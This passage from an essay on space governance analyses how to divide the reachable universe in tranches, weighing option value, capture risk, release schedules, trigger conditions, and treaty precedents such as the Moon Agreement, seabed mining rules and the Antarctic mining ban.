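If later generations will know more about how to divide space, dividing less now has a value that is easy to overlook. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why in 1974. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build on a natural area that it could never restore, and will later learn how much people value the area. If it only compares the average costs and benefits as they look today, it will build too readily, even if it doesn't mind risk, because it ignores the benefit of waiting and building only if people turn out to value the area little enough. Economists call this benefit option value.

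Suppose that two rules for dividing the remainder look equally good today, but one will achieve 0.8 of the attainable value and the other 0.2. If the parties choose now, they get 0.5 on average. If they wait until they know which rule is better, they get 0.8, so the option value of waiting is 0.3. Waiting has this value only if the division is permanent, because otherwise the parties could choose a rule today and correct it later.

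Waiting has a risk of its own, which is that somebody may capture the remainder first. Suppose that capture leaves only 0.1 of the attainable value, and call its probability p. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.8 − 0.7p,

which is more than 0.5 as long as p is below 3/7, or about 43%. The threshold is sensitive to how much people will learn. If waiting would raise the value only to 0.6, it falls to 20%.

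The risk of capture also builds up over time. At 1% a year, the cumulative chance passes 3/7 after about 56 years, and at 0.1% a year after about 560. A wait of a million years, which Ord's figures would permit, makes sense here only if the annual risk is below about one in two million. The risk of capture would therefore probably justify ending the wait long before the expansion of space did.

Nobody has a good estimate of that danger. Forethought expects people to realise, before any probes leave the solar system, that unregulated settlement is dangerous, but warns that "this isn't guaranteed". That expectation is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that the risk is below 43%.

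So far the example compares dividing everything with dividing nothing. If the chance of capture were the same whatever the parties did, one of those two extremes would always be best, and there would be no reason to choose a size in between. A partial first tranche makes sense when it changes that chance. Suppose that p is 50% if the parties divide nothing, 20% if they divide a tenth of the reachable universe, and 10% if they divide half. The expected values are then

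- nothing now: 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45
- a tenth now: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.66 ≈ 0.64
- half now: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73 ≈ 0.62
- everything now: 0.5

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. Each galaxy added to the first tranche reduces option value, so the parties should add galaxies only while doing so lowers the risk of capture enough to outweigh that loss. If dividing the solar system alone also brought the risk down to 20%, it would be better than any of the four, at 0.66.

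Another reason to divide the solar system first is that it is the part someone could seize soonest, gaining the lasting lead that Forethought fears. Its owner could then use the Sun's output to send probes into the rest of space. A lopsided division of the solar system could therefore let the largest owner control the rest, while a fair one might prevent this.

### Who would be satisfied with what

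A first tranche lowers the risk of capture more if those able to seize the rest are content with what they already have. The size of the tranche matters less here than how people's wants grow with resources.

*Stratified Utopia*, which would give near and distant resources to different values, calls wants "mundane" if they reach a limit at a human scale and "exotic" if they grow in proportion to resources. Someone with mundane wants gains nothing from learning that the universe is ten times larger, so a share of the solar system is ample. Someone with exotic wants would get practically nothing from either the solar system (10⁻²⁰ of what they want) or the nearby stars (4 × 10⁻¹⁴). Only a fraction of the reachable universe would make a noticeable difference to them, and a tenth of it would meet a tenth of their demand.

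The 1,000-light-year tranche therefore suits neither of them particularly well, since it is far more than the first person needs and does not visibly help the second. It would appeal to people in between, such as communities that want a star to themselves, well away from their neighbours. People who hope to grow into minds comparable to the most powerful AI systems might also want their own star. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that such growth needs a lot of matter in one place, since signals between stars take years, and that anyone with a small allocation will eventually run out. With 820 people to a star, most of them would still have to share. Dividing the whole Milky Way would give everyone a star, with some left over.

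Some wants concern particular places. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of religious people who care about Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges. More watts would not make up for losing these places, so even a generous first tranche could fail if it gave them to the wrong people.

Conservationists might object to the solar system tranche more than to the other two. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes several proposals to leave other planets and moons as untouched as possible, and to act while human influence on them is still tiny. Supporters of these proposals want to protect each planet or moon as a whole, so a rule allowing the use of one-eighth of its surface would not satisfy them. They would prefer a first tranche of asteroids, or one that gave people sunlight but not the planets.

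People who care about rank are harder to satisfy, because enlarging everyone's share doesn't change their ranking. *Stratified Utopia* doubts that they would compete for distant galaxies, because people show off wealth through the price of what they own rather than its mass, and scarce land near Earth would cost far more per tonne than distant galaxies. The essay also says that rivals could agree not to waste resources on a contest that leaves their ranking unchanged. That seems plausible for individuals, but less so for states, which may fear that a rival with more resources could defeat them.

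Modest wants can also become unlimited when people delegate them. *Stratified Utopia* mentions telling a superintelligent AI to "make me as much money as possible". The owner may want only a comfortable life near Earth, but no first tranche would be enough for an AI that takes the instruction literally.

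## Releasing later tranches on fixed dates

Once North and South have signed a release schedule, such as 30 star systems in each of years 50, 100 and 150, nobody has to judge whether the time is right, and neither state can delay a release by disputing the evidence. The drawback is that each tranche is released on its date whether or not anyone is ready. A schedule can also fix the share rule for every round or leave it to be decided later, and this choice matters more than the dates or sizes of the tranches.

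### Sizes and intervals

Suppose the parties divide a tenth of the reachable universe now and release more every century. If every tranche is a tenth of the original total, the tenth tranche uses up the remainder in year 900. If each is instead a tenth of what is left, the tranches shrink, and 35% of the total is still unallocated after ten of them. Shrinking tranches have the advantage of no obvious last round, since parties have less reason to cooperate once nothing more is coming. But if Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies is right, less than one galaxy would remain after about 225 rounds.

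The parties could also make each interval longer than the last. The staged alternative in the *AI 2040* supplement releases 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. If each date is ten times the previous one, the fifth tranche opens after 100,000 years and the tenth after 10 billion, long after the Sun has burnt out. People alive today would get two tranches within a century, and most of the rest would go to whoever exists much later.

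The last few dates are late enough for the expansion of space to matter. On the standard model, craft leaving Earth in a billion years, when the ninth tranche opens, could not reach about 17% of the galaxies that are within reach now. By the tenth date, that share would be about 83%. Unless settlers further out could take up the distant tranches, the parties would have to release far galaxies early and save near ones for last, instead of opening shells from the inside outwards. They could avoid this if each date after year 100 were double the one before, since the tenth tranche would then open in year 25,600.

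### What a distant tranche is worth today

A party that discounts the future at 1% a year values a tranche due in 100 years at 1/1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its face value. A tranche due in 1,000 years is worth about 0.005%. The figures are much the same for a perfectly patient party that thinks the agreement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year.

The table values whole schedules at that rate, as a percentage of what everything reachable would be worth if the parties divided it today.

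| Schedule | Tenth tranche opens | Unallocated afterwards | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the total every century | year 900 | nothing | 15.9% |
| A tenth of what is left every century | year 900 | 35% | 15.0% |
| A tenth of the total, at dates that grow tenfold | year 10 billion | nothing | 13.7% |

An impatient party would hardly care which of these patterns it got, since the first two tranches supply at least 86% of the value in each. It would also trade away the later tranches for very little. In the tenfold pattern, the tranches from year 1,000 onwards contain 16 billion galaxies, and a party discounting at 1% a year would swap them all for about 95,000 galaxies now. A more patient party, discounting at 0.1% a year, would gladly accept that swap, because a tranche due in 1,000 years would keep 37% of its value.

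### When a future share is already allocated

A schedule that names both the recipients and the dates in effect divides the systems all at once and only delays their delivery. Suppose the schedule assigns South 15 systems in year 100. South can sell that claim today, for the equivalent of about 5.5 systems if buyers discount at 1% a year, or pledge it as security for a loan. From then on, nobody can give those systems to anyone else without taking them from their owner.

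A schedule holds a decision open only if it leaves undecided who will receive the tranche, or what rule will determine who receives it. If someone could sell the tranche today, the parties have already allocated it.

Some rules fall in between, such as "equal shares for everyone alive in year 100", which sets how to divide the tranche without naming the recipients. A person alive today could sell only a claim that depends on living that long, and an unknown number of newcomers would dilute the share. An auction in year 100 leaves the buyers unknown, but if the treaty already specifies who will receive the money, those people can sell their right to it.

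Thomas Jefferson had a similar worry about public debt. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, he argued that the living hold the earth only "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it and take what it yields. If a man could leave his land liable for his debts after he died, he could spend several generations' income from it in his own lifetime. Jefferson imagined French kings borrowing so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the entire rent of France, and said the next generation would owe the Genoese nothing. People alive now could likewise spend later generations' income from space by selling the year-100 tranche and using up the proceeds.

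Banning sales would prevent some of this. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes forbidding people to sell their shares, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. It notes that American law already stops people from signing away Social Security benefits and most pension rights. It cites Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse as a warning, because ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade. A ban may keep ownership widely spread, but a promised tranche would still belong to the people it was promised to, as a pension does even when its owner can't sell it, and so wouldn't be available to anyone else.

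One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario doubts that such sales would be widespread, because there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell their claims. That may be right about galaxies available immediately, but it is less convincing for claims that mature in 1,000 years, which impatient holders would sell for almost nothing.

### Leaving the share rule open

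An open rule also has drawbacks. Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that letting every law lapse after 19 years would create factions that might not otherwise exist. If property rights lapsed on a known date, people who wanted to renew them would fight those who wanted to rewrite them. Property would lose value as the date approached, people would work less steadily, and the shrewd would profit at everyone else's expense.

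Much of this applies to expiring titles, not to a reserve. Madison distinguished land in its natural state from the improvements earlier generations had made, and his case for continuity rested on the improvements. Nobody has improved an unallocated galaxy, so reopening the rule for allocating it puts no one's work at risk.

The concern about lobbying is harder to dismiss. Discounting weakens the incentive to lobby while the date is far off. At 1% a year, a party would spend about 1/21,000 as much to win a share due in year 1,000 as to win the same share now. But the incentive grows as the date approaches, as Madison expected. The parties could leave less to lobby over by guaranteeing that half of every tranche is divided equally per person and leaving only the other half open. However, any share they guarantee to particular people has already been allocated.

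They could instead fix a complete rule now and let later generations amend it. Jefferson rejected this approach for ordinary laws. He thought laws should expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation would prevent bad ones from being repealed. In space, the people promised shares would resist any amendment. That seems a good reason to let the share rule lapse between rounds, provided the treaty sets a fallback in case nobody has agreed on a new rule by the release date. If the fallback is equal shares, anyone who would benefit from equal shares can get them by stalling. If the tranche instead stays closed until there is agreement, nobody can get it by stalling, but it may open later than the fixed date.

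Intelsat shows how a temporary agreement can fix some terms and reopen others. Its interim terms took effect on 20 August 1964, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that these terms gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5%, so the United States needed at least some European support.

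The interim agreement also obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent terms. Those terms had to preserve a single global system, protect what members had already invested and give every party a say in policy. The agreement left open how many votes each country would have and who would manage the satellites. The permanent terms, which took effect in February 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from an American company.

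Both sides accepted this because they expected America's technological lead to shrink. The Americans got a quick start and early control, while the Europeans got a second negotiation from a stronger position. The American negotiators also tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, which shows the risk of a schedule that fixes when talks begin but not when they end. If the first tranche of space made its largest holder stronger, weaker parties would expect to do worse in the second negotiation and would be wise to insist on fixing the share rule now.

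### Which clock to use

The parties also have to decide whether to count calendar years or, as Forethought suggests for temporary laws, subjective time or computation. Calendar years could be a poor guide to how much people have learned. If each decade brought a century's worth of technological progress, the pace Forethought describes, a calendar century would bring a thousand years' worth. A digital mind running 100 times faster than a human brain would experience 2,000 years before a 20-year law expired.

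Counting computation would track this better, but releases would come too close together if computing power grew quickly. Suppose a tranche opens each time the world's computers have done 100 years of work at today's rate. If computing power doubles every year, the first release comes after about six years, the second a year later, and the rest at ever shorter intervals. A party could also bring a release forward by running pointless calculations, most easily if it had collected the most sunlight. Subjective time has a similar weakness if the treaty adds up the experience of all minds, because copying minds would speed up the clock.

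Jefferson based his 19 years on how long it takes one set of adults to replace another. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he calculated that half the people aged 21 or over at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. If medicine or digital copying ended natural death, half of them might never die, and a rule based on Jefferson's principle would never release anything. A rule could instead count newcomers and release a tranche once the people who signed the treaty had become a minority, but people able to copy digital minds could create that many newcomers within hours.

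Calendar dates are probably the safest choice, because nobody can hurry them. If they turn out to be later than necessary, the delay would put only a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The treaty would still need to specify where time is measured, because a century on Earth lasts only about 14 years aboard a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light.

### Taking turns

A tranche may be hard to divide if it contains one especially valuable galaxy, or a place that several groups regard as sacred. The parties may then prefer to give it whole to one of them and let another have the next. *Fairly taking turns* (Mackenzie and Komornik, 2023) studies when this can be fair. In its model, n parties share an endless series of turns, and each may discount the future differently. An allocation is proportional if every party thinks its own turns are worth at least 1/n of the whole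 series. It is envy-free if no party would rather have another's turns.

Whether taking turns can be fair depends on how patient the parties are. If all n parties have a discount factor of δ per turn, the first turn makes up 1 − δ of the value of the series. Only one party can have that turn, so if it is worth more than 1/n, the others together get less than their combined fair share. A guarantee of fairness therefore requires a discount factor of at least (n − 1)/n, which is 1/2 for two parties and 2/3 for three.

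For two or three parties, this much patience is also sufficient. With two, one party divides all the turns into two sets it values equally, and the other chooses. Mackenzie and Komornik prove that this division is envy-free, and give a longer procedure for a proportional allocation among three. *Patience Ensures Fairness* (Brandl and Mackenzie, 2025) extends the proportionality result to any number of parties, but its proof needs a discount factor of at least (2n − 3)/(2n − 2). It also shows that envy-free allocations exist if the parties are patient enough and never prefer a later turn to an earlier one.

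With a discount rate of 1% a year, century-long turns fail this test even for two parties, because the discount factor is 0.37 and both would value the first turn at 63% of the total. Turns could last up to about 70 years for two parties and about 41 years for three. With 195 parties, roughly the number of states, Brandl and Mackenzie's condition would require a turn every three months. If each release date is ten times as far away as the last, the schedule eventually fails at any constant discount rate, however low, because each gap is much longer than the one before.

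Rules that look fair can also fail when parties differ in patience. Giving each turn to whoever has received the least so far works if everyone discounts the future equally. Mackenzie and Komornik give an example where it fails, with two parties whose discount factors are 0.51 and 0.99. The impatient party takes the first turn, which is worth 49% of the total to it, and the patient one then needs dozens of turns to catch up. By then the remaining turns are worth almost nothing to the impatient party, so it never reaches half.

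The parties might also lie about how patient they are. Mackenzie and Komornik prove that, even with two parties, no method can both always give each party at least half and guarantee that honesty is each party's best policy. Rotation in a fixed order rewards honesty, as long as nobody prefers later turns, but it is only approximately fair. With yearly turns and a discount rate of 1%, each party's share would be within about one percentage point of equal.

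Splitting every tranche equally would avoid the problem, since each party would get exactly 1/n of the total whatever its discount rate. The parties would lose the chance to trade, with impatient ones taking more of the early tranches and patient ones more of the later ones. That trade, however, requires the patient parties to trust a promise for centuries. It also leaves nothing in the later tranches for parties who arrive after the bargain, because it fixes in advance who will receive them.

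## Releasing later tranches when a condition is met

Unlike a date, a condition needs someone to judge whether it has been met, and billions of galaxies may depend on that judgement. If North and South agree to release the next tranche only if neither state has sent craft into the remainder, South can keep the remainder closed by sending one there.

Before signing, the parties need to know who certifies that the condition has been met, who can bring it about early, who can block it forever, and what happens if it is never met.

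### Five things a trigger can test

| Trigger | Who certifies | Who can bring it about early | Who can block it for ever | If it never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: all the parties, or two-thirds, vote to open | Whoever counts the votes | Any coalition that is large enough | One party under unanimity, just over a third under a two-thirds rule | Closed, as the holdouts wanted |
| Knowledge: a panel finds that a question is settled | The panel | Whoever appoints the panel | Anyone who can keep the question in dispute | Closed, even if the doubts were trivial |
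| Use: owners are using 80% of the last tranche | Inspectors | Large owners, by building things nobody needs | Owners of more than 20%, by leaving it idle | Closed, while part of the last tranche lies idle |
| Distance: settlers reach a boundary | Astronomers, or the settlers | Whoever has the fastest craft | Only all the settlers together | Closed, at little cost |
| Safety: enforcement works | Engineers | Whoever sets the tests | Anyone who can keep demanding more tests | Closed, as intended |

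MacAskill would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and the effect of that condition depends heavily on how many states must agree. If each of 195 states is 99% likely to consent, and they decide independently, there is only a 14% chance that all of them will. A two-thirds requirement would almost always be met, but it would let 130 states open a tranche on terms that the other 65 detest, and some of those 65 may be able to launch their own probes. If digital minds can vote, a party might also win by making more of them.

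Knowledge triggers suit MacAskill's wish to wait until people are wiser. They work best for technical questions that a proof or an experiment could settle. Moral questions are rarely settled that way, so "until we know more" has no clear end point. Governments face this problem now over deep-seabed mining. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, reports that more than 40 governments support a moratorium until people learn more about the environmental risks. Much of the debate has been about whether anyone knows enough to write mining rules at all. The parties could instead vote once an expert panel has reported, but the trigger would then depend on whether they agree rather than on what they know.

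Releasing the next tranche only once people use what they have rewards waste. This is close to the opposite of Elvis and Milligan's rule, under which heavy use closes the rest of the solar system. A use trigger also gives large owners a veto. If North and South must be using eight of their first ten systems before the next tranche opens, South can block the release by leaving three of its five idle.

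The critic's shells have no opening rule. A distance trigger would open the second shell when settlers reach the edge of the first. At half the speed of light, they would need 2,000 years to travel 1,000 light years, and Earth would not hear of their arrival for another 1,000. The settlers would be the first to know that the second shell had opened, and the best placed to expand into it. If a single probe counts as reaching the boundary, people have a reason to race there. The parties could instead require settlements around a tenth of the stars inside the boundary, which would be harder for a lone racer to fake. Never meeting the condition would do little harm, since people who never fill the first shell probably don't need the second.

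The safety trigger comes from Forethought's nightwatchman proposal. Trials alone can't establish the complete reliability the proposal requires. If engineers run a nightwatchman in n colonies without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that it would fail in fewer than one colony in a billion, they would need about three billion successful trials. So they would have to rely on mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, and such a proof covers only the dangers someone thought to specify.

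A fallback date would keep the remainder from staying closed forever under any of these triggers. This seems reasonable for a trigger that tests agreement, since it stops one holdout from keeping everyone else out. It would be reckless for a safety trigger, because it would open the remainder when enforcement had failed.

### Conditions that close space

The "if... then" agreements in MacAskill's essay for Forethought reverse the default. If the space economy never reaches 1% of Earth's, or nobody certifies that it has, the limits on claims never take effect and space stays open to whoever can take it.

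Companies that want to expand could dispute the measurement in many ways. Someone has to decide whether satellite television is part of the space economy, and what price to put on metal that a company mines in space and uses in its own factories there. A company that never sells anything might report almost no output while its machines multiply.

The threshold also leaves little time. If Earth's economy stood still, a space economy 1% of its size would overtake it in under seven years if it doubled every year, and in just over three if it doubled every six months. Governments would need to have the limits written and the inspectors ready before the threshold was reached.

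MacAskill's other example, in which the limits start once an intelligence explosion has begun, has a worse certification problem. The developers of the AI systems would probably know first, and they or their governments might want to claim space.

### The Moon Agreement

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) requires its parties to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of natural resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible" (Article 11(5)). This trigger applies to the whole solar system apart from Earth. One of the regime's purposes must be to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration. Article 11(3) forbids anyone to own resources that are still in place.

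The agreement makes nobody responsible for certifying that exploitation is about to become feasible, but Article 18 provides a way to raise the question. Once the agreement has been in force for five years, a third of the parties can request a review conference, and the UN Secretary-General must convene it if a majority concurs. The conference must consider how to set up the regime in light of technological developments. A 2019 United Nations paper counted 18 ratifications, so six states could have requested a conference and ten could have obliged the Secretary-General to convene it.

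They could not have made it decide anything, because the agreement has no rule for breaking a deadlock over the regime, and under Article 17 an amendment binds only the states that accept it. It is also unclear whether mining may start before the regime exists. Article 6 lets states doing scientific work use minerals "in quantities appropriate for the support of their missions", which is a loose limit on machines that build more machines.

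Under the Moon Agreement, it is easy to force a meeting and easier to block a result. The major space powers don't need to block one, because they never joined.

The wording "about to become feasible" suits an industry that develops slowly and visibly, but interstellar settlement might not develop that way. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the launches finish within hours, so rivals would have to treat the dismantling of Mercury as the point when exploitation was about to become feasible, and settle the terms before the dismantling ended.

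### Reserved areas on the seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of its minerals. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, argues that rules for asteroids, lunar soil and lunar ice could draw on this regime. She also considers an alternative, tradable mining rights held by states, but this might reinforce national appropriation.

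The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) contains the treaty text, which requires an ordinary applicant to propose an area large enough for two mining operations, divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and submit its data on both. The Authority then has 45 days to choose one part and reserve it for developing states and the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The applicant can mine only the other part.

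The applicant gains nothing on average by concealing that one part is better. Suppose the parts are worth 12 and 8, but the data make both look like 10. If the Authority's choice is effectively random, the applicant is equally likely to get 12 or 8, which averages 10. The applicant would have to make the poorer part look richer to gain on average, so the Authority needs some way to check the data.

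A space treaty could require anyone who claims one star system to survey two, with the second going into a reserve. The parties could then avoid arguing over how large the first tranche should be, because the reserve would grow with every claim.

But a reserve needs someone able to use it. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which revised the seabed regime, ended states' obligation to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. If the Enterprise does not apply to work a reserved area within 15 years, the company that gave up the area may apply for it, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years start when the Authority reserves the area or when the Enterprise begins to operate independently, whichever is later. An area meant for latecomers can therefore return to the company that came first. In space, where some latecomers may not exist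 for centuries, 15 years would be far too short.

### The two-year rule

The 1994 agreement also lets a single state trigger a deadline for mining rules. A state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body, to adopt the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline while an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application under the treaty's general principles.

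This counteracts a veto. The Council adopts mining rules by consensus, so a single objection can hold them up. Individual applications are much easier to approve. If the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommends one, it is approved unless the Council rejects it within a set period, normally 60 days. Rejection requires a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each of four chambers, which represent large consumers of the minerals, investors, exporters and developing states. Three of the chambers have only four members, so two states in any of those three can prevent a rejection.

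Nauru, a Pacific island state, invoked the two-year rule on 25 June 2021, with effect from 9 July, according to *Two-year countdown for deep seabed mining* (2022). The state said that a company it sponsors, Nauru Ocean Resources, would soon be ready to apply. By then, the Authority had been working on its rules for ten years, according to *Nauru and Deep-Sea Minerals Exploitation*.

Members disagreed about what the rule would require if they missed the deadline, particularly whether the Council could consider an application and then refuse it. On 31 March 2023 the Council decided to continue the discussion, according to Nauru's submission to the International Seabed Authority (2023). The deadline passed that July without any mining rules in place. The Council delayed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration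 deal*, and that October Mathlouthi's *The plume carries no flag* (2026) still described them as unadopted.

The default is untested. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that no company has yet applied to the Authority to mine. Nauru could force a deadline, but the deadline had no effect by itself, because a company still had to apply and the Council still had to respond. If the parties to a space treaty want a dependable default, they should write one that takes effect without any further decision.

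Certifying compliance has also caused trouble. Nauru Ocean Resources and a sister company in Tonga sued the Authority after its Commission singled them out for possible breaches of their exploration contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) explains that in July 2026 an international tribunal ordered the Authority to give the companies information they had requested in connection with its inquiries. That is fair to the companies, but a party in space could use the same protections to delay an unwelcome finding.

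### Going around the Authority

The United States never joined the Convention. Congress passed a seabed mining law in 1980 as an interim measure while countries negotiated the treaty, and that law is still in force in 2026. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for deep-sea mining, including in international waters.

The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of Nauru Ocean Resources, then applied through an American subsidiary. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company's latest application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, partly overlapping areas that its Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries hold under contract with the Authority. Other companies then applied too. Alberts and Alegría find that American applications and existing rights in the main Pacific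 mining zone cover about half as much seabed as the Authority's contracts there. Some applications include areas that the Authority had reserved to benefit developing countries.

By late 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American agency in charge, had certified one exploration application from The Metals Company's subsidiary. Conservation groups had sued over the certification, which is not a licence. The agency expected to make its next decision, on a combined application to explore and mine, by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Commercial seabed mining had not begun anywhere.

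The agency argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. The Authority and the European Commission, among others, dispute this. Mathlouthi argues that even if the treaty's rules on allocation don't bind the United States, customary law still requires it to prevent pollution and assess environmental harm. If that is right, basic prohibitions might be more likely than a share rule to bind a state that refuses to join a space treaty, at least in law.

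A veto within the Authority can stop only the parties that remain in it. The longer a condition keeps the remaining space closed, the more reason capable parties have to leave, so a condition that is too hard to meet may protect a reserve less well than an easier one.

Leaving the agreement would also be easier in space. A seabed miner has to land its ore, process it and find buyers, and other governments can make each step expensive. They couldn't put the same pressure on the owner of self-replicating machines around another star, who wouldn't need ports or customers.

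### The Antarctic mining ban

The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in Madrid in 1991, makes release much harder. It bans all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, though people often assume it expires in 2048.

Until 2048, the states with voting rights in Antarctic affairs, called Consultative Parties, can amend the protocol only unanimously. From 2048, 50 years after the protocol entered into force, any one of them can demand a review conference. The conference can adopt a change by a majority of all parties that includes three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. The change takes effect only if three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties ratify it, including all 26 from 1991. Lifting the mining ban also requires a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable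 and on what terms.

So one state can force a meeting, but any of the 26 can block the result, and the ban continues by default. States that became Consultative Parties later have no individual veto over such a change. If a space treaty copied this rule, its founders would permanently hold a veto that parties that came into existence later would never get.

The negotiators gave a blocked majority a way out. If a change the conference adopted is not in force after three years, any party may give notice of withdrawal from the protocol, which takes effect two years later. A single veto can therefore delay a determined state for about five years.

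The ban has lasted for almost three decades, which is encouraging, but no state has had a strong reason to break it, because mining under Antarctic ice would be difficult and the same minerals are available elsewhere. A reserve of galaxies would be worth far more than everything its guardians already owned. The exit clause would also be far more dangerous in a space treaty. If a state left the protocol and started to mine, others could still pressure it to stop, and the damage would be confined to the places it had mined. A state that left a space treaty could launch probes the day its withdrawal took effect, and no later agreement could call them back.

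## The withheld remainder as leverage for continued cooperation

Neither a date nor a condition stops a party from breaking the agreement while it waits for the next tranche. The remainder might, because every party has something to lose as long as part of space is undivided. The argument goes like this:

1. Each party values the tranches it expects to receive later.
2. If a party breaks the agreement, the others can exclude it from those tranches.
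3. Every party believes that the others would go through with this.
4. So every party keeps the agreement.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a party that wants the later tranches and expects to lose them if it breaks the agreement may still gain more by breaking it. A party cooperates if the discounted value of its share of the later tranches is at least as much as it would gain from a breach. In the North and South example, a breach that gained South 20 systems would tempt it if its discount factor were 0.5, because its later tranches would then be worth 13.1 systems today. It would not tempt South at a discount factor of 0.9, when those tranches would be worth 36.6.

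A state's leaders may also be more impatient than the state itself. A head of government who expects to leave office in five years gains little from a tranche due in year 50, however much the country would gain.

### The last tranche

After South receives its last 15 systems in year 150, North has nothing left to withhold. If South could still gain by taking some of North's systems, or by ignoring a ban on mistreating digital minds, the threat of withholding systems would no longer deter it.

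If North foresees that South will turn on it after year 150, it may prefer to block the last tranche. But then neither state expects that tranche to arrive, so the one due in year 100 becomes the last that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier tranche. Cooperation then fails from the start. This happens only if North can block the release. If machines automatically hand over the last tranche to anyone who has kept the rules, South still has a reason to keep them in year 149, and cooperation fails only at the end.

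Economists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If the players know how many rounds there will be, theory predicts betrayal in every round. People behave differently, and according to *Super-Nash Performance* (2019), experiments suggest that they cooperate more at the start of longer games and less as the end approaches.

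In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Fearon (1998) attaches little practical importance to the last round, because small changes to the game can restore cooperation. For example, the players might not all know when the last round is. One advantage of releasing space by a trigger is that it keeps this uncertainty, whereas under a release schedule the players know which round is last.

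### Releasing a tenth of what is left

Tranches that are each a tenth of what is left avoid a last round. If the remainder is R, the next tranche is 0.1R, the one after is 0.09R, and so on. For a party with discount factor d that receives a share s of every tranche, its shares are together worth

s × R × (0.1d + 0.09d² + 0.081d³ + …) = s × R × 0.1d/(1 − 0.9d).

Now suppose that the party could try to seize the whole remainder. It succeeds with probability p, and otherwise forfeits all its later shares. The attempt is worth p × R, so the party cooperates if

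s × 0.1d/(1 − 0.9d) ≥ p.

With s = 0.5 and d = 0.99, the left side is about 0.45, so a party that receives half of every tranche would keep the agreement unless its chance of seizing everything was above about 45%.

R has dropped out of the condition because holding back 99% of space instead of 90% raises the rewards for loyalty and theft by the same proportion. A bigger reserve gives no extra leverage over parties who value galaxies in proportion to their number, but it does help with parties whose wants level off. If South would be content with 20 systems, enlarging the reserve can raise its honest share to that level, leaving it no reason to gamble on theft.

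The length of a round matters much more than the size of the reserve. The figures in the table are for a party that discounts the future at 1% a year and receives half of each tranche.

| Time between rounds | Discount factor per round | Cooperates if its chance of seizing everything is at most | Less than one galaxy left after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.99 | 45% | 225 years |
| 10 years | 0.91 | 24% | 2,250 years |
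| 100 years | 0.37 | 2.8% | 22,500 years |

Unless the parties become more patient, they must choose between strong leverage for a couple of centuries and weak leverage for much longer. Releasing half of the remainder every century, instead of a tenth, would raise the limit in the bottom row to about 11%, but the galaxies would run out after about 35 rounds.

The incentive to cooperate also depends on the number of parties. If 195 states receive equal shares once a year, each has an incentive to cooperate only while its own chance of seizing the remainder is below about 0.5%. Equal shares may seem fair to small states but leave a powerful state with little reason to comply.

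The probability p will also probably change over time. A party could raise it by arming before the deal, or by building on what it received in the first tranche. The condition has to hold in every round, including when a party is at its strongest.

### Putting the first tranche at risk

A breach could cost a party what it already holds as well as what it expects. Suppose the first tranche was a fraction A of everything reachable, and R is the rest. A party that stays loyal keeps its sA and receives its later shares. If it tries to seize the remainder and succeeds, it has R and its original sA, and if it fails it loses everything. The limit on p becomes

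p ≤ s × (A + kR)/(R + sA), where k = 0.1d/(1 − 0.9d).

Size no longer cancels out, as the table shows for a party with a half share that discounts at 1% a year.

| First tranche | Limit on p, yearly rounds | Limit on p, century-long rounds |
|---|---|---|
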